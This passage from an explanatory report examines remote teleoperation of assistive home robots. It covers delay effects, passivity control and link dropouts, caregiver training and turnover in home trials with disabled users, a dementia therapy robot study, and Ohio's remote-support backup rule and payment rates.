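where $T_0$ is the time without delay, $N$ the number of waits and $d$ the delay. If setting down a cup takes 10 seconds and six waits, a delay of 0.3 seconds stretches it to 11.8 seconds, and one of 3.5 seconds stretches it to 31.

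While they waited, the students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even their breathing could move it enough to spoil a precise alignment.

Home connections are much faster than that, and recent experiments have tested shorter delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot slowed down as the delay grew. The first statistically significant losses of both speed and accuracy appeared between 200 and 300 ms. The statistics imply only ten participants, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Driving a robot's base is also a different task from guiding its hand.

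*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested arm-like movements in a simulation where operators reached for targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm with up to 200 ms of extra delay. Delay especially affected fine work, where people overshot, waited and corrected backwards. Reducing the total delay below about 100 ms brought little further benefit. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) studied delayed reaching with a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback device. It dropped its 100 ms condition when it moved from simulation to a real robot, citing earlier work that found such short delays mattered little.

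The effect of delay depends at least as much on the task as on the length of the delay. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a humanoid that copies its operator's movements with a delay of only 54 ms. When the researchers added more delay, the share of ping-pong balls it returned fell from 80% to 20%. Stacking cubes, which stay still while the operator waits for the picture, only slowed from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds.

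*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) comes closest to a full test over a real network. Three operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels, over a local connection, several emulated networks and a real remote link. Typical one-way delays were as high as 392 ms for commands and 523 ms for video. The wire reached its target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the one failure.

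Attempts over the local connection also took the longest, with a median of 125.7 seconds against 92.4 in the fastest condition. Delay can't have caused this difference, but with nine attempts per condition, practice or chance could have. The study still shows that people can do delicate work over a delayed connection when they can pause safely.

An automatic driver may be less able than a person to adapt to delay. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) delayed the camera picture for a lane-keeping program in 180 simulated runs. The program drove reliably with delays of up to about 150 ms, but by 225 ms it was failing in most runs. No human was steering, so these limits don't apply to a care worker, but they show that performance can drop sharply as delay increases.

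Under delay, an operator can make a small movement and then wait for the picture to update before moving again. This move-and-wait strategy is safe only if nothing important moves during the wait. In a home, it can work for picking up a pair of glasses from the floor, but it is risky for feeding, because the person may cough or turn their head while the operator is looking at an old picture.

### How delayed touch makes a robot shake

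Black had switched off his arm's force feedback, so his students couldn't feel how hard the arm was pressing. They sometimes pressed it against the table so hard that it couldn't move sideways, and the mistake could go uncorrected for several rounds of moving and waiting. The same mistake on a person's shoulder would have been a serious accident. HUG would let the operator feel the pressure, but with a delay, which can cause a new fault.

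Take the same 0.3-second round trip, split equally between the two directions:

1. The care worker moves her hand forward. The robot's hand follows 0.15 seconds later and meets a table.
2. She feels nothing for another 0.15 seconds and keeps going, so commands to press harder are already on their way.
3. The force reaches her hand and builds up quickly. It pushes her hand back.
4. The robot hasn't yet received her retreat and is still pressing. HUG therefore goes on pushing her hand back after it should have stopped.
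5. The robot finally pulls away from the table, and the force on her hand disappears. Her tensed arm springs forward, and the robot hits the table again.

If each swing is larger than the last, the robot hammers on the table. A stiff surface makes this worse, because a small movement raises the force steeply.

Engineers describe the problem as one of energy. A cushion can give back the energy somebody puts into it, but no more. They call such an object passive. At the operator's end, the energy exchanged is

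$$E = \sum f\,v\,\Delta t$$

where $f$ is the force between her hand and the station, $v$ is the speed of her hand and $\Delta t$ is a short time step, perhaps a thousandth of a second. The product counts as positive while she pushes against the force and negative while the force pushes her back. If the robot is touching a passive object, $E$ should never fall below zero.

Suppose the robot presses a springy cushion that resists with 40 newtons when pushed in 5 cm. The care worker takes one second to push in that far and one second to come back out, at constant speed. Without delay, she puts in 1 joule and gets 1 joule back, and $E$ returns to zero. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, she feels the force from an earlier position. It is too weak on the way in, so she puts in only 0.49 joules, and too strong on the way out, so she gets back 1.42. $E$ ends at −0.93 joules. The motors supplied the extra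 energy by following outdated signals, and this energy can add to the next swing.

### Damping the extra energy

Time-domain passivity control keeps this account while the robot is running. One piece of software, the passivity observer, adds up the energy. When the total falls below zero, a second piece, the passivity controller, applies damping, a force that opposes movement in proportion to its speed, much as honey resists a spoon. The required amount is

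$$\alpha = \frac{-E}{v^2\,\Delta t}$$

If $E$ is −0.0001 joules, the hand is moving at 0.05 metres per second and a step lasts one millisecond, then $\alpha$ is 40 and the damping force is 2 newtons. Over that step, the damping absorbs 0.0001 joules, bringing $E$ back to zero.

Because of the delay, neither side has current information about the other, so each compares the energy coming out on its own side with a delayed record of the energy that went in on the other. *Multi-DoF Time Domain Passivity Approach Based Drift Compensation for Telemanipulation* (2019) explains that this method removes only as much energy as necessary, whereas some older methods always apply enough damping for the worst case. It can also handle varying delays and lost messages.

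To keep the system stable, the controller removes part of the force sent back to the operator. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Redundant Aerial Manipulator* (2020) describes this step for a flying robot arm. With less force returned, a hard table may feel softer than it is, and the force may change as the damping starts and stops. This matters if the operator is trying to judge how firmly the robot is holding someone's wrist.

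The controller on the robot's side alters the commanded speed, which reduces precision. If the operator moves her hand at 5 cm per second and the controller limits the robot to 4 cm per second for half a second, the robot's hand ends up 5 mm behind hers. These errors can add up, and the resulting drift between the two hands is tolerable when the robot is closing a cupboard but much less so when it is holding a spoon to someone's lips.

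Newer versions reduce the drawbacks. *Enhancing the Force Transparency of the Energy-Reflection Based Time Domain Passivity Approach* (Panzirsch, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extends a variant that prevents drift, improving the feel of the forces. Panzirsch also co-wrote the SMiLE researchers' 2020 overview.

Passivity control stops the shaking but doesn't make contact safe. A robot can be stable and meet the passivity condition while pressing steadily on someone's chest, so it also needs a separate force limit that works without the operator.

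### Goals instead of motions

Much of the trouble comes from sending every small movement across the network. If the operator instead tells the robot to pick up the cup, the robot can make the corrections itself using fresh sensor readings. In the earlier example, this reduces six waits to one. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* draws the same distinction for cars, where high-level advice tolerates somewhat more delay than remote steering.

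DLR calls this supervised autonomy, and relatives use it on their tablets. They don't have to steer the robot by video, which caused collisions in SRS. The German astronaut Alexander Gerst, who commanded Justin from the space station, found it a relief that he could leave some tasks to the robot without specifying every step.

A goal can still fail if the scene has changed since the robot sent the image. If the cup has moved slightly, the robot can still carry out "pick up the cup" by locating it again before reaching, but "close the hand at this point" would fail. When the target is a person's mouth, the robot has to keep tracking it until the movement ends and stop if it loses sight of it.

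The bigger limitation is that people usually call for help because the robot's own abilities have failed. If Justin can't recognise the cup, "pick up the cup" may not appear on the tablet. Shared control is then a useful compromise, because the user or operator still steers while the software keeps the movement suited to the task. DLR gives the example of holding the spout of a water bottle over a glass, and compares it to a car's lane-keeping system.

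*Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) tests a related idea over a live mobile network with real congestion, although the workspace is simulated. A learned program blends its own actions with the operator's commands. The program runs next to the workspace and reads the workspace's state directly, while the operator relies on feedback sent over the network.

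With a home robot, it makes sense for the remote operator to give it a goal first, then try shared control, and steer the arm directly only if both fail. Direct control will probably also be the slowest of the three, since the operator does most of the correcting.

### When the link drops

A lost connection is an extreme delay, and the worst response is to carry on with the last command. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm would move half a metre during a two-second dropout with nobody in control. The robot therefore needs a timer that stops it when commands no longer arrive. If commands normally arrive every 20 ms and the timer stops the arm after five are missing, the arm travels 2.5 cm before it starts to brake.

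A timer that short may stop the robot constantly on poor Wi-Fi. Moving slowly again helps, because at 5 cm per second the robot can wait half a second before stopping and still travel only the same 2.5 cm. The designer can then set a strict limit near the user's body and a looser one on the far side of the room.

After stopping, the robot should enter the safe waiting state for its task. For EDAN, that means braking its wheels and handing control back to the user, who may be able to drive home with the joystick. The robot also has to announce by voice that the operator has gone. Otherwise the user may keep talking to someone who can't hear them, or wait for help that isn't coming.

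*TEAR* proposes a more ambitious answer, in which the robot can switch to a trained onboard control program when delay, jitter or packet loss gets too bad. That makes sense for handling an orange, but with a spoon near someone's mouth, it would return control to the kind of automation that may have needed the operator's help to begin with. Letting the robot finish alone is reasonable only if it could have done the step without the operator.

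When the connection returns, the arm could jump if the network delivers two seconds of stored commands at once or if the care worker has moved her hands in the meantime. The robot should discard the stored commands and stay still until she has seen a current picture, matched HUG to the arm's actual position and deliberately taken control again.

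## What helpers had to learn and do in home trials with disabled users

The SMiLE demonstrations took place in laboratories and mock-up flats. A few other projects have let people who can't use their arms drive a robot in their own homes. Network delay matters much less there, because the user is usually in the same room as the robot. But somebody still has to switch the robot on, lay out the spoon, and free the robot when it drives too far under the bed. Published accounts of these trials are mainly about the controls, with most details about the helpers in the methods sections and appendices.

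Much of the evidence comes from one household. Henry Evans and his wife Jane, his main caregiver, have been helping researchers develop assistive robots since 2011. A brain stem stroke in 2002 left Henry quadriplegic and unable to speak, but he can turn his head and click a mouse button with his left thumb.

### A week with two researchers in the house

*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2019) describes seven days in September 2016 when Henry had free use of a PR2, a wheeled, two-armed robot about the size of a person. He steered it through a web page that showed the view from the robot's head, and he moved the cursor with a head tracker. Each click moved the gripper between 1.5 and 25 cm. Before he clicked, a yellow outline showed where the gripper would end up. He used the robot for 22.5 hours over 16 sessions and carried out 59 tasks, including feeding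 himself yogurt, shaving and rubbing lotion on his shins.

Two researchers lived in the house that week and watched every session, but did not help Henry with the controls. They plugged and unplugged the robot's power cord so that it could move between rooms, and engaged its safety stop when he had finished. Whenever he used the robot to pick up the electric shaver, they connected a cable to it.

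Before the trial, the researchers went through the manufacturer's safety instructions with Henry and Jane and wrote them an eight-page manual, which included ways to recover from errors. They taught Jane to power up the robot, press its emergency stops and drive it with a PlayStation joystick. The software started by itself when the power came on, so the daily set-up was mostly laying things out. Henry usually asked for the tools to be put within the robot's reach, for example a spoon and a bowl of yogurt beside his bed. Grice and Kemp compare this with what a caregiver could do but don't report how long it took.

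Jane never used the joystick that week. The robot may never have needed rescuing, or the researchers may have handled problems that she would otherwise have dealt with. Grice and Kemp report that the trial finished without incident, but they don't say how often a helper stepped in.

Henry found the most successful use himself. He had the robot hold out a hairbrush in one hand and a towel in the other, so he could scratch his head and wipe his mouth whenever he liked. In one session he stayed comfortable for about two and a half hours without asking anyone for help, and in another for an hour. He said it "completely obviated the need for a human caregiver once the robot was turned on". For most of that time the robot stood still while Henry moved his head to the brush, so it was close to a safe waiting state even while doing the task.

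Henry also tried a robot built to help people feed themselves. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports laboratory tests with nine able-bodied people and eight people with disabilities who had difficulty eating unaided, followed by a test in which Henry fed himself at home. The laboratory groups are useful for comparing users, but the home test again depended on Henry, who knew this kind of robot far better than a new owner would.

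### Seven resets with a head-worn controller

In August 2023 Henry spent another seven days testing a different way of controlling a robot, using head movements. Padmanabha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Independence in the Home*, attached a motion sensor to a chin strap, which Henry had suggested because it would stay put during spasms. He used the sensor to drive Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with one telescoping arm. The further he tilted or turned his head, the faster the chosen part of the robot moved. That part stopped when he brought his head back to within 10 degrees of its starting position.

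Henry could also put the robot into an idle mode with his mouse button, but at first this took at least three clicks. After two days he pointed out that his hand often clenches when he coughs, has a spasm or sees the robot do something unexpected. From the third day, holding the button down made the robot idle, so an involuntary clench would stop it.

The researchers recorded a reset whenever a critical error forced one of them to put the robot or the room back in order. Thirteen of the 17 predefined tasks needed no reset. Counting the extra tasks, the paper's appendix lists seven resets in 27 attempts. In two cases a researcher pressed the emergency stop because the robot was about to hit Henry, and he was nervous and had frozen.

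Freezing is dangerous with these controls because the robot keeps moving as long as the user's head stays tilted. Henry had a way to stop the robot and more experience than almost any other user, but both times the researcher stopped it for him.

The other resets were less urgent:

- The robot's base got stuck under the bed.
- A blind cord slipped out of the gripper.
- The gripper knocked over a cup.
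- A drawer accounted for two resets. The arm was too weak to open it fully, and Henry spent more than 13 minutes trying to grasp a roll of tape inside before a researcher helped him reach it.

Someone in the house could fix any of these problems in about a minute with almost no training. But if the user is alone until four o'clock, a robot stuck under the bed is no use to him until then.

Each day Henry moved his blanket, wiped his face with a tissue and put the tissue in a bin. This took him 16.5 minutes on the first day and just under nine on the last, though he was slower on the fifth and sixth days than on the fourth. There were seven resets, four in the ten attempts of the first three days and three in the 17 attempts after that. The tasks changed from day to day, so the fall in resets doesn't reliably measure learning.

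Henry also had help that doesn't appear in the count of resets. For some tasks the researchers moved a screen in front of him, fitted a spoon with a larger handle or taped a foam block to the fridge so that the gripper could grasp it. They also tested semi-autonomous control that lines the gripper up with an object, which cut the time to fetch a drink can from just over 11 minutes to just over three. But they had to type in the names of the objects to look for. Unless a product let the user do that, a caregiver would have to.

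Stretch has also been in the Evans home as part of a longer project. Ranganeni (2024), in *Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders*, credits much of the project's success to an occupational therapist. The therapist worked out what Henry wanted to do and made tools for it, including a pusher for the buttons that adjust his bed and a hitch for towing a cart. Ranganeni also thanks staff at Hello Robot, the manufacturer, for fixing bugs and hardware problems. A household that bought the robot outside such a project would have to find this help elsewhere.

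### Forty hours of practice for a four-legged robot

In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot with an arm at the home of Samuel Kunz, who uses a powered wheelchair. He drives the robot with a mouth-operated joystick and can ask it by voice to go to an object. When it arrives, he steers the arm himself.

At home, Kunz has his own stop control, a button he presses with his chin. One press cancels whatever the robot is doing and disconnects his controls, and a second press reconnects them. The button is useful because he can press it without speaking or moving his hands. Scheidemann and colleagues do not describe what a caregiver did during the trial or who else could have stopped the robot.

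Kunz did seven tasks three times each. He steered the robot entirely himself in the six attempts at pouring water and plugging in his wheelchair, and nobody had to intervene. Thirteen of the 15 attempts that included autonomous driving also succeeded without intervention. In one of the other two, the software misrecognized what he said and sent the robot to the wrong object. In the second, it failed to determine where the robot should go, and someone else had to step in. Scheidemann and colleagues say that Kunz could have completed both tasks by switching to manual control.

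These results followed about 40 hours of training over eleven sessions. Kunz was preparing for Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology, where he had to manage two robots within a time limit. A home user with one robot would probably need less practice. Even so, Kunz had a short time to try out the objects before most of the home tasks. Scheidemann and colleagues say they studied only one person partly because operators are difficult to train.

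During a qualifying run in the competition, Kunz mistakenly switched to manual control before a robot had reached its destination. The program coordinating the robots failed, and he had to steer both of them by hand for the rest of the run. A trained operator made this mistake, so a caregiver who hasn't used the controls in months could too. The software should accept a takeover at any point, or at least show the helper when it is safe.

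### Two experiments with people in the caregiver's role

In the home trials, the user did most of the driving. Two laboratory experiments give some idea of how well someone else would drive the robot, although neither recruited working caregivers.

Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, compared ten people with motor impairments with 13 people without. The 13 "could serve as a caregiver" but came from the general population. Participants around the United States used their own computers to drive a Stretch robot in a real kitchen. They had to park it in front of the fridge, pick up a cube from a table, and take a piece of rubbish from the stove to a recycling bin. Everyone tried the tasks with the standard settings and with settings they had chosen.

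The people with motor impairments did at least as well as the potential caregivers. They completed all three tasks, although one man couldn't use one of the standard settings because his head-operated device couldn't hold down a button. All 13 potential caregivers finished the first two tasks, but two failed the recycling task with their own settings. The potential caregivers averaged one error each when picking up the cube with their own settings, compared with 0.2 for the people with impairments. One person made five of the caregivers' 13 errors, so the difference may be due to chance.

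Workload ratings were similar with both kinds of settings, although the potential caregivers found their own settings slightly more demanding and frustrating. Practice mattered more for handling objects, and most people were faster on their second attempt whichever settings they used. One potential caregiver said that "having so many buttons makes me nervous", and some moved the robot in short, separate steps for fear of damaging it. The experiment did not measure how well people understood what was happening around the robot.

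Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, asked 20 people to visit an older person by telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels. A small humanoid robot played the older person. The participants were 29 on average. Eighteen had links to a university and 14 had a technical background, so the group probably found the software easier than most caregivers would.

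In one mode, helpers steered the robot and it slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they picked a destination on a map and the robot drove there, although they could take over at any time. The simple task was to find the resident, have a short conversation and return the robot to its charging station. The complex task was a safety check of whether the front door was closed, a tap was running or objects on the floor could trip someone.

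| Measure | Simple task, assisted driving | Simple task, autonomous navigation | Complex task, assisted driving | Complex task, autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished every part, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Own rating of performance, out of 5 | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| How much they felt they had learned about the surroundings, out of 7 | 5.58 | 5.53 | 5.25 | 5.42 |

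Olatunji and colleagues conclude that automation helped with the simple task and manual driving with the complex one. The participants' ratings support this, but the number who finished does not. The modes are also harder to compare because people who took over for more than half of an autonomous run were counted as having finished in the assisted mode. The complex task involved more work in both modes, with overall workload scores of 49, compared with 41 for the simple task.

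The results for awareness are more worrying. During the safety check, an object that could have caused a fall lay on the floor in the robot's path. Although looking for such objects was part of the task, only eight of the 20 noticed it while steering, and nine with autonomous navigation. Yet they rated how much they had learned about the surroundings at more than 5 out of 7. A caregiver who checks a home by robot may sincerely believe she has looked carefully and still have missed a hazard on the floor.

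Twelve people switched from autonomous to manual driving, nine of them during the complex task. Some switched because the robot was stuck or they had given it the wrong instruction, but others couldn't tell what it was doing or feared a collision. A stand-in supervisor needs to tell these situations apart, because she gains little from the automation if she takes over every time the robot pauses to plan a route.

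### What a caregiver has to learn

A caregiver can learn the robot's daily setup fairly easily because she practices it often. She has to charge the robot, clear the floor, put things within its reach and check that the user's controls work. After his week with the chin strap, Henry suggested a quick-start card that shows what each head movement does and that a user could put away after a few days. A similar card for the caregiver should include a picture of the emergency stop and stay on the robot.

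Recognising a failure is harder to learn, because the robot may look normal until it moves. The sensor on Henry's chin strap sometimes drifted, probably because of magnetic interference, and the drift was worse when his legs shook in the wheelchair. He couldn't tell that it had drifted until the robot moved by itself. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest that the software could use the sensor's confidence reading and ask the user to reset the sensor when the reading is low. That would be much better than training every caregiver to spot a drifting sensor.

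To take control, the caregiver has to know how to move the robot as well as stop it. That may mean using a joystick or a ten-button screen whose layout the user may have customized. A separate caregiver's screen with the standard layout would help because it would look the same in every home.

The best evidence on how long people take to learn to control such a robot comes from the other half of Grice and Kemp's study. Fifteen people with severe motor impairments, who had never used the PR2, controlled it over the internet from their own computers. After a ten-minute video, they spent an average of 72 minutes on guided practice and a training task. Another participant failed the training task twice after three hours of guided practice and dropped out, so the 72-minute average somewhat understates the time needed.

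The 15 participants then had to fetch a bottle and bring its straw to the mouth of a dummy. Twelve managed it, in an average of nearly 29 minutes, though one took 77. So an hour or two of training may be enough for someone to complete a task slowly when nothing is urgent, but it wouldn't prepare them to rescue a person trapped under the robot's arm. These participants used a computer for more than eight hours a day on average, so a caregiver who rarely uses one might need longer.

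A trained caregiver can also forget how to help. Jane learned to use the joystick and then had no reason to touch it all week. If she had needed to step in six months later, she would probably have remembered the red button but might have struggled to back the robot away from the bed. None of these trials retested a helper after a long gap, so they don't show how quickly the skill fades. The problem is worse with a more reliable robot, because helpers get almost no practice if it fails only twice a year.

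Ideally, the robot's design would reduce how often helpers need skill to stop it and free the user. Grice and Kemp adjusted the PR2's arms to yield more easily when someone pushes them, so a helper could move an arm aside without knowing which mode the controls were in. A manufacturer could also add a large button that makes the robot back slowly away from the user. Each caregiver should then practise stopping the robot and freeing the user every few months, with the robot switched on and the user present.

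### How staff turnover multiplies training

Jane is always the same person, but paid caregivers leave, and each replacement has to learn about the robot from the beginning. If a household has $n$ paid caregivers, a share $q$ of them leaves each year and each newcomer needs $h$ hours of training, the household needs

$$H = n\,q\,h$$

hours of training a year, on top of the original $nh$ hours. The table shows the result for four caregivers at three illustrative turnover rates. The half-hour for learning to stop the robot is an assumption. The other training times come from the PR2 novices, with the video included, and from Kunz's preparation for Cybathlon.

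| What each newcomer learns | Training per person | 25% leave each year | 50% leave each year | 100% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot and free the user | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Drive it through a simple task | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Reach competition standard | 40 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |

At 50% turnover, teaching everyone to stop the robot takes an hour a year, which any care agency could manage, but training everyone to competition standard would take two full working weeks. Turnover is therefore a strong reason to give paid caregivers only the simplest jobs and leave the difficult driving to the user or a remote operator.

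If all four caregivers practise the simplest skill for half an hour twice a year, refresher training adds four hours a year, which is more than newcomers need to learn it even at 100% turnover. The trainer's time is extra. The trainer may well be a relative like Jane, or the user himself, who is the only person certain to be there whenever a new caregiver starts.

Turnover also creates gaps in coverage until newcomers are trained. If two of the four caregivers leave each year, each works a quarter of the shifts, and each replacement waits four weeks for training, an untrained person would be on duty for two weeks' worth of shifts a year, or about one shift in 26. The rota would still show those shifts as covered. The agency could train newcomers before their first shift, or the user could limit the robot to safer tasks until the newcomer has learned to stop it.

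### Time saved and time added

Grice and Kemp hope that robots will reduce the burden on caregivers, and Henry's hours with the brush and towel show how that might happen. But a caregiver gains only if the help the robot replaces takes longer than the work it creates:

time saved = care replaced − set-up − rescues − training − standing by

Training is usually a small part of the time a helper spends. At 2.8 hours a year, it comes to less than half a minute a day. Standing by can take much longer than everything else combined.

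With practice, Henry could eat about one spoonful of yogurt every five minutes with the PR2, so a bowl of 20 spoonfuls would take him 100 minutes. Suppose a caregiver could feed him the same bowl in 15 minutes, and setting out the spoon and yogurt for the robot takes her five. The robot saves her ten minutes if she can leave after setting up, but if she has to stay in case he chokes or the arm malfunctions, she spends 90 minutes more than if she had fed him herself.

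Henry might still prefer to feed himself, which is a good reason to have the robot even if it saves Jane no time. Grice and Kemp's 15 novices found the PR2 useful, but were typically neutral about whether they would prefer it to a human caregiver. Kunz was also neutral for tasks in which he did all the steering, but slightly favoured the robot when it did some of the steering itself.

The brush and towel compare much better. Suppose Henry would otherwise ask for help four times an hour, and each request takes a minute. Over two and a half hours, the robot would replace ten minutes of care, or five after subtracting set-up time. Jane would save only a few minutes, but she would get two and a half hours without interruption and might be able to sleep or go out. We can't tell from the 2016 trial whether she could safely leave the house, because two researchers were there the whole time.

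## Hours without cover in a dementia robot trial, and Ohio's backup rule

In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a robot for people with dementia in nine homes for a week each. A researcher visited on the first day and helped with the first session where possible. After that, unlike in the Evans house, households managed the robot largely by themselves. The robot could run a session without a human operator, but only three of the nine people did all their sessions alone.

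### A therapy robot that depended on relatives

The robot leads cognitive stimulation therapy, in which a person with dementia talks about pictures, proverbs and familiar places to exercise memory and language. A relative or a professional usually leads the one-to-one version, in three 45-minute sessions a week. Many relatives can't keep up this schedule. Akinrintoyo and Salomons cite a large trial in which only 40% of pairs completed at least two sessions a week, and other studies that attribute the difficulty to limited time, stress and lack of training. A robot that ran the sessions alone would avoid all three problems.

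Co-STAR is a small robot in an enclosure, with a microphone and a tablet. The user unlocks the tablet and presses start, and for about half an hour the robot shows pictures and asks questions about them. It talks and gestures, but it can't drive around or pick anything up. If no helper comes, the user only misses a session. The trial is therefore good evidence of how much people depended on helpers, but not of physical risk.

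All nine participants had a clinical diagnosis of dementia. Their average age was 80, and five lived alone. All could still give informed consent, so people with more advanced dementia would probably need more help.

At one session a day, the group should have completed 63. They completed 31, which Akinrintoyo and Salomons describe as roughly half. But one man, whom they call Gideon, did three on his first day. Counted by days, the result is lower, because participants used the robot on 26 of the 63 days and missed 37. The reasons for the missed days were:

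- no caregiver was available (10)
- technical failures, such as lost power or unstable internet (8)
- loss of interest (7)
- trouble with the tablet (6)
- other things to do (6).

Two people probably account for nearly all of the first ten. Henry, who was 98 and lived alone, did no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. Priscilla missed two days when her daughter couldn't come. If all seven of Henry's days belong in that category, the two account for nine of the ten.

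Helpers mattered on some of the other days too. Esther couldn't make the swipe that unlocks the tablet, which anyone in the room could have done for her. Gideon unplugged the system and lost two days. Adding the technical and tablet problems gives 24 missed days on which a capable helper might have made a difference. Having a willing helper at home wasn't always enough. Benjamin's partner lived with him and wanted him to use the robot, but she struggled with the tablet and the robot kept losing the Wi-Fi.

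People who lived with a partner or relative averaged 4.3 sessions, compared with 2.8 for those who lived alone. Akinrintoyo and Salomons attribute the gap to caregivers' help, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Gideon, who lived with his partner but needed no help, did eight sessions, and without him his group's average falls to 3.0. Priscilla lived alone and did five, because her daughter came and worked the tablet each time. Caregivers were present for 16 of the 31 sessions, and Gideon did more than half of the other 15.

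Six of the nine households reached two sessions in the week, a higher share than the 40% in the human-led trial. But these households had seven chances rather than three, and they only had to keep it up for one week, while the device was still new.

Relatives who joined in sometimes benefited too. When the robot asked Ray whether he had ever ridden a motorbike, his daughter learned that he had. Akinrintoyo and Salomons recommend giving such robots one mode for use alone and another for use with a caregiver. The same design would suit a robot arm, which could offer to feed someone only after a helper had confirmed being in the house.

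### How long people are alone

When a robot can move things near a person, a helper's absence can have worse consequences than a missed session. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares support in care homes and private homes. In a care home, staff are usually on site and make scheduled rounds. In a private home, support comes from family, visiting carers or community services, "often with long gaps between visits". Families often have to set up and troubleshoot the technology too.

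The same number of hours of care can leave gaps of very different lengths. Ray had professional caregivers three times a day as well as a son at home. Someone with no relatives nearby who had three one-hour visits, starting at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m., would be alone for two stretches of four hours and one of thirteen. A single three-hour visit would leave them alone for 21 hours at a time.

Relatives who answer calls can fill some of this time. The share of the day without cover is

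$$U = (1-p)(1-a)$$

where $p$ is the share of the day when a paid caregiver is present and $a$ is the share of calls that a relative answers during the rest. Suppose a paid caregiver is there for 6 hours out of 24, so $p$ is 0.25, and a relative answers 60% of calls in the remaining 18 hours. Then $U$ is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30% of the day, which is 7.2 hours.

A second relative who also answers 60% of calls helps less if both are absent at the same times. If their absences are independent, the chance that both miss a call is 0.4 × 0.4, and the uncovered share falls to 12%. But relatives tend to sleep at the same time, and many work at the same time. Suppose 8 of the 18 hours are at night, and each relative answers 15% of calls at night and 96% during the day, which still averages 60%. The chance that both miss a call at night is then about 72%, which leaves 5.8 hours uncovered.

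| Who answers when the paid caregiver is out | Hours uncovered per day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| One relative | 7.2 | 30% |
| Two relatives, absent independently | 2.9 | 12% |
| Two relatives, both usually asleep at night | 5.8 | 24% |
| Two relatives, always absent at the same times | 7.2 | 30% |
| Two relatives, never absent at the same time | 0 | 0% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the hours when helpers are free matter more than the number of helpers. For example, a neighbour who works nights may fill more of the gaps in cover than a third relative with an office job.

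For the man with the cup, whose robot arm gets stuck about once a day, a 30% gap would mean about two unanswered calls a week if the failures came at random times. He could cut this sharply by switching the arm off at night. In the example, one relative misses only 4% of daytime calls, so the gap would shrink from 7.2 hours a day to 24 minutes. But then neither a person nor the arm could bring him water at night.

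The calculation also overstates cover, because it counts an answered call even when the relative is forty minutes away. For any task in which the robot's arm touches the man's body, all 18 hours without the caregiver are uncovered.

### Ohio's remote staff and the person who can come

Ohio pays for a service that splits supervision between a remote worker who is awake and someone who can come to the home. Under rule 5123-9-35 of the state's administrative code, off-site staff assist people with developmental disabilities at home through sensors, cameras and live two-way calls. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Few people used the service at first, with 170 users out of more than 37,000 eligible people in January 2017, according to the Nisonger Center, a disability research centre at Ohio State University. The number of users later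 more than doubled.

The Ohio Administrative Code's *Home and community-based services waivers* (2026), which took effect in January, sets out the staff's duties. Ohio amended the rule again in July, but the only change listed in *Residential Resources Committee Meeting* (2026), slides from OPRA, an association of care providers, concerns billing.

Remote staff work from a monitoring base, which can be an office or a private area in a worker's home. During the service, they must stay awake, respond in real time and do no other work. The provider must train them, check their backgrounds and have enough of them on duty, but the rule doesn't limit how many homes one worker can cover. Workers don't have to watch a screen constantly, since a seizure mat or a door sensor can alert them.

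In an emergency, the worker immediately assesses the situation and, if necessary, calls the police, fire or ambulance service before contacting the backup support. The worker stays in touch with the resident until somebody arrives. In Ohio, unlike in SRS, the professional answers before the relative, so relatives aren't called about problems that can be settled by talking.

The backup can be an unpaid relative or friend whom the resident chooses, or a paid care agency. The backup must respond in an emergency, when the resident needs help in person for any other reason, and when the equipment stops working. Each resident's written service plan names the backup, gives contact details and sets a reasonable time for the backup to arrive, based on the resident's needs. An agency also needs a written agreement with the remote provider. The state added this requirement in the January amendment,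 according to the Register of Ohio.

A 2024 version of the Ohio Administrative Code's *Home and community-based services waivers* also required the backup person to acknowledge each emergency request verbally. The 2026 version doesn't include this requirement, and instead requires the provider to record when its staff contacted the backup and when the backup arrived and left. Those records could be used to show afterwards that help came late, but a verbal acknowledgment lets the worker know right away whether to try someone else. The rule doesn't require a second backup in case the first doesn't answer.

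In the worked example, a remote worker could answer every call during the 18 hours when the paid caregiver is out. But if the backup is the same relative who misses 40% of calls, then for 7.2 hours a day only the emergency services could come to the resident in person. They are a reasonable last resort for a seizure, but not for a minor problem such as a robot stuck under the bed.

Paid backup costs more than unpaid backup. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Billing Unit, Service Codes, and Payment Rates for Remote Support* (2026) sets the rate at $2.37 per 15 minutes with unpaid backup and $3.53 with paid backup, or $9.48 and $14.12 an hour. Covering 7.2 hours a day would cost about $68 with a relative on call and $102 with an agency. If the agency has to send someone, it bills for that person's time separately. The difference of $4.64 an hour is roughly the price of keeping a paid person on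 standby, which relatives do for free.

### Consent, cameras and outages

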